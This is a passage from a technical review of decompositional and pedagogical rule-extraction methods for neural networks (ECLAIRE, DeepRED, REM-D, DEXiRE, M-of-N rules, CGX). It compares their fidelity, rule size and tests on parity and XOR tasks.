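Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues recommend setting μ between 0.00001N and 0.0001N for ECLAIRE, but all of the best values in their main results are higher. The recommended range is also hard to apply. On every dataset in the table except MiniBooNE, it ends at two examples or fewer, which has no effect because a node needs at least two examples to be split anyway. On MiniBooNE, the range is about 1 to 13 examples, but they report that runs with μ below 0.0005N, or about 65 examples, took more than six hours.

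The main results suggest starting between 0.0004N and 0.005N instead. Lower values may sometimes be better, since the best value on MAGIC was the lowest the group tried, as was the best value on Letters (0.0001N) when they replaced C5.0 with CART. ECLAIRE needs a lot of tuning for each task, which they call a clear limitation. For users who would give up a little performance for a more readable rule set, they suggest 0.0002N to 0.0005N, though most of their best values were higher.

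The group chose μ by performance on the test examples, which makes the reported scores somewhat optimistic. On the tumour tasks, they tried 14 values for ECLAIRE and only three for REM-D, so ECLAIRE had more chances to score well by luck.

### Intermediate rules, layers and data

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested three other ways to reduce ECLAIRE's work, each on its own. They used MiniBooNE and a network with five hidden layers:

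| What ECLAIRE used | Loss of fidelity | Number of rules | Extraction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate rules without the 25% lowest in confidence | Very small | Lower | Lower |
| Every third hidden layer | Very small | About half | About half |
| Half of the training examples | At most 0.5 percentage points | About half | About half |

ECLAIRE ranks the intermediate rules by confidence and drops the lowest before it translates any of them. If 40 examples satisfy the premise of a rule for class A, and 38 of them belong to A, the rule's confidence is 95%. With 20 intermediate rules in each of five layers, ECLAIRE would run the learner 5 × 21 = 105 times without pruning. Dropping the lowest quarter of the rules would reduce this to 5 × 16 = 80.

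Confidence does not measure how many examples a rule covers. A rule that covers two examples and is right on both has a confidence of 100% and ranks above one that is right on 950 of 1,000. Ranking by confidence alone can therefore keep rules that fit a few examples by chance and discard broad rules that are slightly less precise. The small loss on MiniBooNE suggests that this did little harm there, perhaps because the other layers supplied votes for the same examples.

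ECLAIRE can simply skip a layer, whereas DeepRED and REM-D would have to learn rules directly from a layer further back. Using every third hidden layer in a network with five leaves at most two layers. Fidelity hardly fell, which suggests that the layers' rules largely repeat one another and that the vote benefits less from extra layers than the comparison with a random forest implied. The experiment did not show which layers are most useful or whether the result holds for other networks.

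Using half of the training examples cut extraction time by about half, so ECLAIRE's running time on MiniBooNE grew roughly linearly with the data, far more slowly than in the cubic worst case. Some of the reduction in rules may be due to μ rather than to the smaller training set itself. If μ stayed at the same number of examples, halving the data doubled its share of the data and made the trees stop growing earlier.

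Half of MiniBooNE's training data is still about 52,000 examples, so these results are weak evidence about small datasets. Zilke and colleagues gave DeepRED 10%, 25%, 50% or all of the training examples. On artif-II and letters, fidelity improved when they went from 10% to 25%, but adding more data after that often reduced it, which they could not explain. One possible reason is that they could compare only successful runs. More data made failure more likely, so the successful runs with large training sets may have used coarser trees.

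On parity, by contrast, fidelity rose steadily with the amount of data, and half of the training examples were enough for DeepRED to find sensible rules. Each small group of neurons in the parity network compares two values, so the examples used to train the trees must cover every combination of those two values, but not every combination of all eight inputs. Randomly discarding examples is therefore safe only if the rest still cover the combinations each tree has to learn.

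### Final rules

A finished rule set can still contain rules that contribute little. Zilke tested this on artif-I by leaving out one rule at a time. Removing any of the four rules in the DeepRED rule set described above lowered fidelity by at least 4 percentage points. The pedagogical baseline's rule set had similar fidelity, about 92%, but contained 35 rules and 265 terms. Several of its rules could be removed with little effect.

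REM scores each final rule with a formula that Mashayekhi and Gras proposed in 2015 for rules from random forests. The score depends on how many training examples the rule covers and classifies correctly, how many it covers and misclassifies, and how many terms it has. Short, accurate rules that cover many examples score higher. ECLAIRE does not consider coverage when it ranks intermediate rules by confidence.

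A clinician can also name preferred features, in order of importance. A rule's score rises by x/2 if it tests the first feature, by x/3 if it tests the second, and so on, where the constant x sets the strength of the preference. Shams and colleagues tried this on the rules for MB-ER with four genes picked at random and ranked equally. With x = 5, each gene added 2.5 to a rule's score. Three of the four genes then appeared more often in the top 70% of the rules. The fourth, ERLIN2, did not, possibly because few other rules contained it or because those rules were too long and specific to rank highly.

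The group used the scores to rank rules and did not measure how deleting the lowest-scoring 30% would affect fidelity. REM-D combines its rules by voting, so deleting more rules for one class than for another could shift predictions towards the class that kept more. The bonus reflects what a clinician considers medically relevant, which may differ from what the network relies on. A rule set pruned with the bonus could therefore look more plausible to the clinician while describing the network less faithfully.

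## Retraining the network or changing the form of the rules

Pruning makes rule sets smaller, but it doesn't make the hidden layers easier to describe. A tree still needs many splits for a neuron that depends slightly on dozens of others, or for one whose activations matter at several levels. One can retrain the network before extraction so that each neuron has fewer connections and behaves more like an on/off switch. Alternatively, one can keep the network unchanged and use a form of rule that suits neurons better than a plain conjunction.

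### Retraining a network for DeepRED

DeepRED had recovered eight-input parity from a network that Zilke and colleagues built by hand, with at most two incoming connections per neuron. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) could not repeat this with fully connected networks of the same shape that had learned parity by ordinary training. They suspected that DeepRED had succeeded because the hand-built network's connections were sparse, so they retrained networks to remove connections before running DeepRED.

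Their procedure, weight sparseness pruning, works on one connection at a time:

1. It picks a connection between two neurons that have so far lost few of their other connections. This spreads the removals evenly over the network.
2. It sets the connection's weight to zero and retrains the network.
3. If accuracy recovers to within 1% of its original level, the connection stays out. Otherwise, the procedure restores the earlier weights.
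4. It moves on until it has tried every connection once.

Some removals cause a steep fall in accuracy that retraining the remaining weights can make up for. RxREN, which DeepRED uses to remove inputs, does not include this retraining.

An optional earlier step, activation polarisation, pushes activations towards the ends of their range. The hidden neurons in these networks have activations between −1 and 1. For each neuron, the step takes the average distance of its activations from zero, written ρ̂, and compares it with a target ρ of 0.99. The penalty for missing the target is

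ρ log(ρ / ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ̂)).

With natural logarithms, a neuron with an average distance of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.31, and one with 0.95 has a penalty of 0.025. Training minimises the usual error plus β times the sum of these penalties. β starts at zero and rises by 0.1 at a time until accuracy falls, and the procedure then restores the last weights before the drop. A neuron that outputs 0.99 for every example would also meet the target while carrying no information, but the accuracy check limits how often this happens.

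González and colleagues also changed DeepRED itself. CRED's original simplification merges two rules by keeping only the variables they share, with the looser limit for each. For example, the premises (a ≤ 0.3 AND b > 4 AND c > 2) and (a ≤ 0.2 AND b > 3 AND d > 2) become a ≤ 0.3 AND b > 3. This method proved too aggressive for deep networks. González and colleagues' version merges two rules, drops a term or deletes a rule only if doing so makes the intermediate rules more accurate. In the thesis behind the paper, *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks* (2017), González compared 293 pairs of runs with and without this step. The step raised the accuracy of the final rules on the training examples in 123 pairs and lowered it in seven.

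### What retraining did to the networks and the rules

The test used 20 Boolean functions of 6 to 14 inputs. Nineteen were random combinations of AND, OR and NOT, and one was eight-input parity. Each network had three hidden layers and trained on every combination of inputs until it made no mistakes, so a rule set's accuracy equaled its fidelity to the original network.

The two kinds of retraining turned out to work against each other. These are averages over the 20 networks, calculated from the figures that González gives for each function:

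| Retraining | Weights removed | Average distance of activations from zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.71 |
| Connections removed | 91% | 0.47 |
| Activations polarised, then connections removed | 57% | 0.88 |

After losing most of its connections, a network has to perform the same task with fewer neurons, and those neurons then use more of their output range. Polarising the neurons before removing connections prevents this, but fewer connections can then be removed.

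Both forms of retraining gave DeepRED far fewer and simpler intermediate rules. One of the functions is true when x1, x3 and x5 are all true, or when x2 is true and x0, x3, x4 and x5 are all false. From the polarised and pruned network, DeepRED extracted these rules:

- IF h3,1 ≤ −0.10 THEN true
- IF h2,6 ≤ −0.99 THEN h3,1 ≤ −0.10
- IF h2,6 > 0.88 THEN h3,1 ≤ −0.10
- IF h1,0 ≤ −0.01 AND h1,8 > −0.01 THEN h2,6 ≤ −0.99
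- IF h1,5 > −0.01 AND h1,8 ≤ −0.01 AND h1,9 > −0.93 THEN h2,6 > 0.88
- IF x1 AND x3 THEN h1,0 ≤ −0.01
- IF x5 THEN h1,8 > −0.01
- IF NOT x5 THEN h1,8 ≤ −0.01
- IF x2 AND NOT x3 THEN h1,5 > −0.01
- IF NOT x0 AND NOT x4 THEN h1,9 > −0.93

The retrained network gives ten intermediate rules with 16 terms. Every test on a first-layer neuron has a single replacement, so merging creates no extra combinations and gives the two correct rules directly. Without retraining, the network gave 17 intermediate rules with 43 terms. Merging those produces ten combinations, of which four are contradictory and five are "x1 AND x3 AND x5" plus an unnecessary term. DeepRED has to simplify these combinations to get the same final function.

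Retraining made the extracted rules smaller but did not improve their fidelity. When DeepRED could use all combinations of inputs, it recovered almost every function with at least 95% accuracy, with or without retraining. Retraining did affect how many thresholds each neuron needed. When DeepRED could test activations only against zero, accuracy fell clearly for networks that had lost connections but had not been polarised, as expected from their more evenly spread activations. Polarised networks showed no significant loss under this restriction, although DeepRED found no usable split for one of the 20 functions.

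Retraining also helped when examples were scarce. González and colleagues gave DeepRED between 10% and 90% of the combinations, tested the rules on the rest, and compared the results with those of C4.5 trained directly on the inputs. Without retraining, DeepRED did not differ significantly from C4.5, so using the hidden layers had no measurable benefit. After connections were removed, DeepRED did significantly better than C4.5 with 10%, 25% and 50% of the combinations. With 25%, it did better on 16 of the 20 functions. The networks had trained on every combination, so their hidden layers could hold information about combinations missing from C4.5's training data. Retraining apparently made that information easier to extract.

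Parity remained the exception. When DeepRED received all the input combinations, the best configuration reached 90.2%, on a network with some connections removed but no polarisation. The network's first-layer neurons depended on only a few inputs, and the rules for them were perfect. When DeepRED received only some of the combinations, no configuration did better than chance on the rest, and accuracy fell with more examples. C4.5 had the same problem. González and colleagues left parity, which had prompted the approach, to further research.

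The procedure would also be slow on larger networks. It retrains the network for at least 1,000 passes through the data for each connection it tries. The biggest network in the experiments had 846 connections. The MNIST network that Zilke and colleagues used for DeepRED had 7,900, so trying each one would take almost eight million passes.

### Binarising the hidden layers with DEXiRE

Polarisation encourages neurons to act like switches, whereas DEXiRE (Deep Explanations and Rule Extraction) forces them to. Contreras and colleagues presented it in 2022 in *A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization*. The method goes through these steps:

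1. It copies the network, replaces the activation function of every hidden neuron with one that gives only −1 or 1, and trains the copy further to recover its accuracy.
2. It runs the training examples through the copy and records the binary activations.
3. For each class and each hidden layer, it finds the neurons and values that occur most often. Together these form the activation pattern of the class.
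4. It turns the pattern into Boolean rules for each layer and removes rules that are inconsistent or apply to too few examples.
5. It learns rules that predict the binary activations of the first hidden layer from the inputs.
6. It substitutes backwards through the layers until every rule tests only inputs.

In step 5, if the task has two classes, DEXiRE adds a layer that learns one threshold for each input. With more classes, a single threshold is too crude, so DEXiRE uses a decision tree instead.

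A binary neuron needs only one test, so there is no need to search for thresholds on hidden activations. The activation patterns can also be informative. In a network that detects forged banknotes, one neuron in the second hidden layer was typically 1 for one class and −1 for the other, so it effectively separated them. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) explains that *NEUROLOGIC* also starts from activation patterns, partly because earlier tree-like rules were often unfaithful to the network.

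Contreras and colleagues compared DEXiRE with ECLAIRE on six public datasets. Rule length here is the number of terms in a rule set:

| Dataset | Rule length, DEXiRE against ECLAIRE | DEXiRE's accuracy and fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.8 against 6.4 | Lower |
| Diabetes | 8.4 against 11.8 | Higher |
| Banknotes | About 13.8 for both | About equal |
| Iris | Shorter | Comparable |
| Digits | Shorter | Much lower |
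| Wine quality | Longer | Comparable |

DEXiRE's rules used up to 74% fewer terms than ECLAIRE's, but only 25% fewer on breast cancer and 29% fewer on diabetes. On digits, the short rules described the network poorly. DEXiRE discards a rule if it covers too small a share of its class, and people write the same digit in many ways, so the discarded rules probably covered the less common forms. Lowering the minimum share to 25% brought accuracy and fidelity closer to ECLAIRE's, though still lower, with 57% fewer terms.

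DEXiRE was also faster on five of the six datasets and about as fast on banknotes. Contreras and colleagues report a best improvement in running time of 197%. A running time cannot fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that DEXiRE was almost three times as fast. All six datasets are smaller than MiniBooNE, where ECLAIRE was slow.

### Which network do the rules explain?

Retraining changes the network that the rules are supposed to explain. This isn't a problem if the retrained network replaces the original, but if the original stays in use, its owner needs to know whether the rules still apply to it.

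González always measures fidelity against the original network, not the retrained one, so the published accuracies show how well the final rules match the original network's predictions. Measuring against the retrained network would have given the pruned networks an unfair advantage, because they may be up to one percent less accurate than the originals, and rules that copied their new mistakes would have scored well. Some evidence suggests that removing connections improves a network, but she does not consider it strong enough to assume that the altered network is always the better one to imitate.

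The same reasoning does not extend to the intermediate rules. In the example above, neuron h1,0 kept its role, since one of its tests stood for "x1 AND x3" both before and after retraining. But neuron h1,8 changed from something DeepRED needed four premises over five inputs to describe into one that indicated whether x5 was true. A reader who wanted to know what h1,8 does in the original network would get the wrong answer from the rules extracted after retraining.

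These networks also made no mistakes initially, so a version that lost 1% accuracy disagreed with the original on at most 1% of examples. As with input pruning, the guarantee is weaker for less accurate networks.

DEXiRE similarly trains the binary copy to stay faithful to the original network, then compares the final rules' predictions with the original's. But its activation patterns describe the copy, whose weights have changed, so the claim that DEXiRE explains the actual model instead of a surrogate is only partly justified. One could test this claim by checking how often the sign of each hidden neuron's original activation matches its binary activation for the same example.

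### M-of-N rules

Another option is to keep the network and change the form of the rules. An M-of-N rule lists N conditions and applies when at least M of them are true. For example, a rule might require at least 3 of 5 symptoms. Expressing this with ordinary rules takes one rule for each way of choosing three symptoms from five, which makes ten rules with 30 terms in total.

M-of-N rules suit neurons because a neuron also adds up its inputs. If a neuron has five inputs that are each 0 or 1, all with a weight of 1, and it becomes active when their sum exceeds 2.5, the rule "at least 3 of the 5 inputs are 1" describes it exactly. M-of-N rules date from the early 1990s. Odense and d'Avila Garcez revived them in 2020 in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* to find out how well rules can describe each layer of a deep network.

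Their method uses the network's weights, unlike the tree-based methods. To describe one neuron, it takes these steps:

1. It chooses the threshold on the neuron's activation that gives the most information about the network's predicted class.
2. For each neuron in the previous layer, it chooses the threshold that gives the most information about the test from step 1. If the connecting weight is negative, it reverses the condition.
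3. It sorts the conditions by the size of their weights, largest first.
4. For every N, it takes the first N conditions and tries every M.
5. It keeps the rule with the lowest value of E + βC, where E is the share of examples on which the rule is wrong, C is its complexity and β sets the price of complexity.

Sorting by weight cuts the number of M-of-N rules the method must try for a neuron with 25 inputs from about 419 million to about 325. The method finds the best rule if the inputs can take every combination of values, but it may miss a better one if they are correlated.

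Complexity is the number of terms that the rule would need as plain conjunctions, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. One neuron in a network for Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, responds to a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. Raising the price of complexity led to three different rules for it:

| Rule | Conditions listed | Terms as plain conjunctions | Complexity | Printed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
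| 5-of-13 | 13 | 5 × 1,287 = 6,435 | 0.49 | 0.025% |
| 3-of-4 | 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.14 | 0.043% |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13% |

The 5-of-13 rule fits on one line but is equivalent to 1,287 plain rules. The complexity measure is based on the long version, so it may overstate how hard the rule is to read.

The printed errors are probably a hundred times too small. For the last layer of a network on MNIST, the paper's text gives an error of 0.013% for fairly simple rules, but its table shows 0.4% even for the most complex ones. If the three errors above are really 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%, the 3-of-4 rule is the best choice at β = 0.1, a value used elsewhere in the experiments.

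M-of-N rules are not always shorter. Suppose a neuron is active when input a is true or when b and c both are. Two plain rules with three terms in total describe it perfectly. No single M-of-N rule over the three inputs can describe it perfectly, because a counts as much as b and c together, and the best one is wrong on one of the eight input combinations.

A single M-of-N rule also cannot express parity, but a short set of rules that combine M-of-N tests can. An odd number of eight inputs are true if at least one but not at least two are true, or at least three but not at least four, and so on. This takes four rules with two M-of-N tests each, compared with 128 plain rules. Some older pedagogical methods build trees with M-of-N tests at their nodes, and these trees could in principle express parity in this way.

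### Which layers have short and accurate rules

Odense and d'Avila Garcez first checked their search for M-of-N rules against CORELS, a slower method that finds optimal rules within set limits. On a small network for rating cars, the M-of-N rules matched the first hidden layer on 90.3% of examples and the second on 98.4%. CORELS rules of similar complexity reached 93.4% and 99.05%. On a network for DNA sequences, CORELS ran out of memory, while the M-of-N search took 700 seconds and reached 89%. The search could therefore be partly responsible for any failure on larger networks, but these results suggest that the loss from using it is modest.

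They then trained three networks on MNIST, each with two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 neurons and an output layer. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. The researchers described each layer with rules that took the network's own activations as inputs, so errors in one layer's rules did not affect another's. The results are therefore a best case for any method that then merges its rules.

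Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule for the internal layers that was both short and accurate. In the two networks trained end to end on the classification task, the layer of 128 neurons was the hardest to describe with rules. Making its rules more complex could not reduce their error below a certain level. This is likely because each neuron there has many inputs that hardly matter individually but together change the result. A short rule has to leave these inputs out, and a long one gives them all equal weight. The researchers concluded that rule extraction "may be impossible" as a general way to explain a network's internal logic. They tested only one form of rule and one search method, so others could still give better results.

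The activation function affected the complexity of the rules. One network used tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1, and another used ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and has no upper limit. The lowest possible error was about the same for both, but the tanh network reached it with much simpler rules. The suggested explanation is that fewer inputs have a marginal influence when activations flatten out at the extremes. This fits the results on polarisation and suggests that the choice of activation function can provide some of the benefit before any retraining.

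The output layer was much easier to describe:

| Dataset | No price on complexity | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 100% accurate, complexity 0.03 | 99.9% accurate, complexity 0.024 |
| MNIST | 99.6% accurate, complexity 0.7 | 98.7% accurate, complexity 0.06 |
| Fashion MNIST | 99.3% accurate, complexity 0.28 | 98.8% accurate, complexity 0.06 |

This did not hold for the third MNIST network, which learned its internal layers by reconstructing images without class labels. Only its output layer was trained to classify the digits. Its internal layers were generally easier to describe than those of the other two networks, but no M-of-N rule, however complex, was accurate for its output layer. The researchers could not explain the reversal.

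Good agreement on ordinary images is also weak evidence of agreement on unusual ones. The researchers took 1,000 images that had been slightly altered to fool the MNIST network, which misclassified all of them. When they replaced the output layer with M-of-N rules, 376 of the predictions became correct, which they saw as a possible defence against such attacks. As an explanation of the network, however, the rules failed on at least those 376 images, so their fidelity on the 1,000 images was at most 62.4%.

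Odense (2019), in *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks*, proposes using rules only for the output layer, where they work. A short rule explains the output in terms of a few neurons, and another method, such as LIME, shows which parts of the image activate each neuron. This keeps more of the network's structure than a purely pedagogical explanation, and errors in the rules cannot build up from layer to layer. However, it provides no rules for the layers below.

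### Rules in a hierarchy

In *Extracting Interpretable Hierarchical Rules from Deep Neural Networks' Latent Space*, Wang and Paschke (2023) still aim for rules that draw on the internal layers. Their method, EDICT (Extracting Deep Interpretable Concepts using Trees), uses a hierarchy of decision trees to find concepts the network has learned and generate rules from them.

Wang and Paschke report that EDICT was faster than existing decompositional methods on several datasets and gave more interpretable rules, but they claim only competitive accuracy and fidelity. Odense and d'Avila Garcez's objection to hierarchies in deep networks still applies unless every rule is extremely simple. The ten rules from González's retrained network are that simple, but they describe a function of only six inputs.

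## Tests on XOR and other constructed tasks

In a constructed task, researchers know the function that assigns the classes, so they can check whether the extracted rules recover it. Most such tasks in this literature are versions of XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Greedy tree learners have great trouble with XOR, so it is a good test of whether hidden activations give a learner useful information beyond the network's predictions.

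### DeepRED on eight-input parity

Parity extends XOR to more inputs. Zilke built a network for the eight-input version by hand, because training one "isn't trivial". Its layers, from input to output, have 8, 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2 neurons, and they form seven copies of a unit that compares two values. In each unit, one neuron is active when both values are 1, another when both are 0, and a third when neither of the first two neurons is active. Four units compare the inputs in pairs, two more compare the results, and the last one determines the class.

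Zilke and colleagues gave DeepRED 150 of the 256 possible inputs and tested its rules on the other 106. Their baseline, C4.5 trained on the network's predictions, received the same 150. DeepRED's rules matched the network on every test input, while the baseline never did better than 50%.

C4.5 fails because no single input carries any information about the class. Of the 256 possible input vectors, 128 have x1 = 1, and half of those have odd parity and half even. The classes stay balanced after each further split until the tree has fixed seven of the eight inputs, so only the last split has any information gain. In a random sample of 150 vectors the classes don't balance exactly, so C4.5 does find small gains, but they are due to chance.

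More training examples can make C4.5 less accurate on XOR, because two inputs that differ in one place always belong to opposite classes. Suppose C4.5 has seen 255 of the 256 inputs and grows its tree until every leaf holds a single class. The missing input then falls into a leaf with exactly one other input, since any larger group would contain both classes. These two inputs differ in one place, so the tree gives the missing input the wrong class. This probably explains why González and colleagues saw C4.5's accuracy on unseen inputs fall as they trained it on more of the combinations.

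DeepRED avoids the problem because each of its trees has to predict a test on one neuron, and each neuron in this network depends on only two values. One neuron, for example, is active only when x1 and x2 are both 1, which is true for a quarter of all inputs, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. A split on x1 puts every active case on one side and lowers the average entropy to 0.5 bits, a gain of 0.311 bits, and a split on x2 completes the tree. The neuron that combines the results of its two neighbours is just as easy to predict, and its first split also gains 0.311 bits. No tree has to learn XOR directly, because the network already breaks each XOR into steps that a greedy learner can learn.

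Very few examples can therefore be enough. For four-input parity, Zilke and colleagues show that four of the 16 inputs can cover every case within each unit:

| x1 to x4 | x1 and x2 differ | x3 and x4 differ | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | No | No | Even |
| 1101 | No | Yes | Odd |
| 1000 | Yes | No | Odd |
| 0110 | Yes | Yes | Even |

Each pair of inputs takes all four possible values, and so does the pair of results in the middle columns. The share of examples needed shrinks as the number of inputs grows. For eight-input parity, four well-chosen examples would again cover every case in every unit, and they are only 1.6% of the 256 possible input combinations.

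This is a best case, and C4.5 could easily miss it. DeepRED offers each tree all the columns of the preceding layer, whether or not they feed into the neuron. In the four examples above, x3 is always the opposite of x1, so a tree predicting whether x1 and x2 are both 1 could just as well split first on x3 as on x1. All four inputs tie for the first split. Choosing the wrong one produces a rule that fits the four examples but fails on others. Larger random samples make such coincidences rarer, which may be why DeepRED needed far more than four examples in practice. Offering each tree only the columns with non-zero weights would also help, but only in a network with few connections.

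### Parity in trained networks

The hand-built network has the structure of the function it computes, which a network trained on examples is unlikely to learn. When González and colleagues trained fully connected networks of the same shape on parity, DeepRED did no better than chance on unseen inputs.

They traced the failure to the first hidden layer. Most of the logic lay between the inputs and that layer, and each set of rules there depended on most of the eight inputs and overfitted the examples. So DeepRED's trees faced a task much like the original one.

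The function and the layer sizes were the same, so DeepRED's success with the hand-built network must have come from the way Zilke wired it. His experiment shows that DeepRED can use a helpful structure to recover a function that C4.5 cannot, but it does not show that training creates such a structure. On González and colleagues' 20 Boolean functions, DeepRED had a significant advantage over C4.5 only after retraining.

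### Two artificial functions

Zilke and colleagues also used two networks that had learned their tasks by training. Both tasks have five inputs. Input x1 takes one of three values and x2 one of five, while x3, x4 and x5 can be any number between 0 and 1. In both tasks, an example belongs to class A if x1 = x2, or if x1 > x2 and x3 > 0.4. Each task adds one more way into class A:

- artif-I: x3 > x4, x4 > x5 and x2 > 0
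- artif-II: x5 > 0.8

All other examples belong to class B. A tree can manage the comparison of x1 with x2 because they have only 15 combinations of values, but it needs a staircase of splits to compare x3 with x4. Zilke and colleagues therefore expected artif-I to be hard for the baseline and artif-II to be easy.

The results fit that expectation. On artif-I, DeepRED's best rule set was slightly more faithful than the baseline's and far smaller, with 12 terms against 265. On artif-II, the baseline's rules were much more faithful than DeepRED's and used fewer terms. DeepRED had 23 successful runs there and the baseline had at most 12, so a shortage of successful runs does not explain DeepRED's worse result.

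However, the result on artif-I is weak evidence that the hidden layers helped. Input pruning had removed x4 and x5 before extraction, leaving only the part of the function that artif-I shares with artif-II, and that part suits a decision tree. Zilke and colleagues did not apply input pruning to the baseline, so C4.5 could still use many of its splits to approximate the comparisons. If they had run C4.5 on x1, x2 and x3 alone, it might have found equally short rules.

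The DeepRED paper does not establish why the method did poorly on artif-II. One plausible reason is that a neuron in the first hidden layer adds up several weighted inputs, so a threshold on its activation corresponds to a slanted boundary in the input space. DeepRED has to approximate that boundary with a staircase, even where the function needs only a single split at x5 = 0.8. Extracting rules through the hidden layers can therefore turn an easy task into several harder ones. The parity network did not have this problem because its inputs were all 0 or 1.

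### XOR among ten inputs

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made XOR harder in another way, by hiding the two relevant inputs among eight irrelevant ones. Their 1,000 points are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every input, and the network, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons, learned the task by ordinary training. These are averages over five folds:

| Method | Fidelity | Accuracy | Rules | Extraction time |
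|---|---|---|---|---|
| PedC5.0 | 53.0% | 52.6% | 1 | 0.2 seconds |
| DeepRED with C5.0 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 9,150 | 391 seconds |
| REM-D | 88.2% | 88.4% | 3,337 | 116 seconds |
| ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 91.8% | 87 | 4 seconds |

PedC5.0's only rule has no terms and always predicts the more common class, which accounts for 52.6% of the examples. C5.0 trained on the true classes gave the same rule, as expected, because an accurate network's predictions on the training examples nearly match the true classes. PedC5.0 therefore got almost no information from the network that C5.0 lacked. The network had learned from the same examples to classify new points, but in these experiments a rule learner could use what it had learned only through the network's activations.

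Unlike the parity network, this one was not designed to help rule extraction. The 35-point gap between PedC5.0 and REM-D is therefore the clearest evidence that hidden layers formed by training can guide a greedy learner to a function it would otherwise miss. However, a function of two relevant inputs is much easier to learn than parity over eight.

ECLAIRE's rules seldom tested anything but the relevant inputs, x1 and x2, whereas a significant share of the rules from REM-D and DeepRED relied heavily on irrelevant ones. Someone reading REM-D's rules to learn which inputs affect the network's output could easily be misled, even though those rules agreed with the network on 88% of examples. ECLAIRE still produced 87 rules of about three terms each, though two rules of two terms each would describe the function.

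ECLAIRE's lead of about three points over REM-D is harder to interpret. Its 3.2-point lead in fidelity is barely larger than REM-D's standard deviation of 3.1 points across the folds. REM-D also needed a much larger minimum split size to finish in time, so the two methods did not use equally detailed trees.

The baseline results are also open to question because C5.0's winnowing option was on in every run. On XOR, x1 and x2 look useless individually, so winnowing may have discarded them before C5.0 built the tree. The group published no XOR results with winnowing off.

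### The same task with other rule learners

The gap could reflect a weakness of C5.0 instead of a limit on what predictions alone can reveal. Hemker and colleagues tested several other learners on the same task in 2023. RIPPER builds its rules greedily, as C5.0 builds its trees. Bayesian Rule Sets (BRS) first generates candidate rules and then selects a small set of them, while the column generation in CGX searches for whole premises:

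| Method | Uses hidden layers | Fidelity | Accuracy | Rules | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPER on the network's predictions | No | 53.5% | 53.8% | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| BRS on the network's predictions | No | 91.3% | 95.5% | 9.0 | 80.9 |
| CGX-ped | No | 92.4% | 96.7% | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| CGX-dec | Yes | 92.4% | 96.7% | 3.6 | 10.4 |

Without access to the hidden layers, BRS and CGX-ped did about as well as ECLAIRE, while the greedy RIPPER failed, as PedC5.0 had. The hidden layers therefore seem to make up for a greedy learner's short-sightedness, but a learner that can evaluate x1 and x2 together does not need that help on this task. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose XOR because it is difficult for ordinary rule learners and pedagogical methods, whereas Hemker and colleagues call it relatively simple, and each description is right for the learners they had in mind.

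CGX's one-point lead over ECLAIRE means little. Hemker and colleagues' figures for ECLAIRE and PedC5.0 match those published in 2021, including the standard deviations, so they probably come from the earlier experiments and from different networks from those used to test CGX.

The task may also have favoured column generation by accident. If CGX took its thresholds from the deciles, as Dash and colleagues did, one of them was the median. For evenly spread inputs, the median is close to the true threshold of 0.5, and in a sample of 800 examples it typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.014. Two rules with the right inputs and thresholds at the medians would be about 97% accurate, close to the 96.7% that CGX reached. Setting the true threshold at 0.55 would make the test fairer.

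CGX's rules were wrong on 3.3% of examples but disagreed with the network on 7.6%. The task has two classes, so whenever the rules and the network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The network must therefore have been wrong on at least 4.3% of examples, which makes the rules more accurate on average than the network they were supposed to explain. They recovered the function behind the data but did not reproduce many of the network's mistakes.

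The hidden layers could have helped correct those mistakes, but CGX-dec found no correction worth keeping. A likely reason is that a well-trained network makes few mistakes on the training examples, so there were few to learn from.

Hemker and colleagues suggest that a network's predictions can guide column generation to better rules than the true classes do. On XOR, column generation trained on the true classes averaged only 81.1% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points, which suggests that it failed completely in some folds. The true classes in this task contain no errors for a network to smooth out, so differences in settings or in the search are a more likely cause of the low accuracy than the lack of a network's guidance.

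### New queries and voting

All these baselines were also handicapped by seeing the network's predictions only for the training examples. A pedagogical method can also create new inputs and run them through the network. TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) does this so that it doesn't run short of examples as its tree branches.

For eight-input parity, a program could run all 256 inputs through the network almost instantly and write a rule for each of the 128 with odd parity. Zilke and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline could match DeepRED if it had all 256 examples, although a greedy learner would also have to keep splitting when no split has any gain. DeepRED's advantage on parity therefore depends on a restriction to the training examples, which anyone who has the network could avoid by running other inputs through it.

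The restriction is more reasonable on real data. González and colleagues point out that a network's response to implausible inputs may be meaningless, and that rules that capture it may be needlessly complicated. They also cite a 2002 comparison of TREPAN variants in which the variant that created no new examples did best. But neither parity nor the ten-input XOR has implausible inputs, so the objection fully applies to the tasks where hidden layers helped most.

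It is less clear that querying the network for more points would let C5.0 solve the ten-input task. Wherever a tree splits x1, each side is half one class and half the other, so extra points would not reveal a good first split. They would let the tree keep growing after several useless splits, until it happened to split x1 near the middle and x2 became informative. This is a prediction, since none of these tests included a baseline that queries the network.

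ECLAIRE also differs from PedC5.0 in using voting. It pools rules from three hidden layers, whereas PedC5.0 has one tree. Voting alone cannot explain the result on XOR, because a vote among copies of an empty rule is still a guess. REM-D also beat PedC5.0 by 35 points, compared with ECLAIRE's 38, without pooling separate rule sets for each layer. But a random forest trained on the network's predictions might close much of the gap. Its trees choose among random subsets of the inputs, so some would split on x1 or x2 first by chance and could then find the other. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not include a forest.

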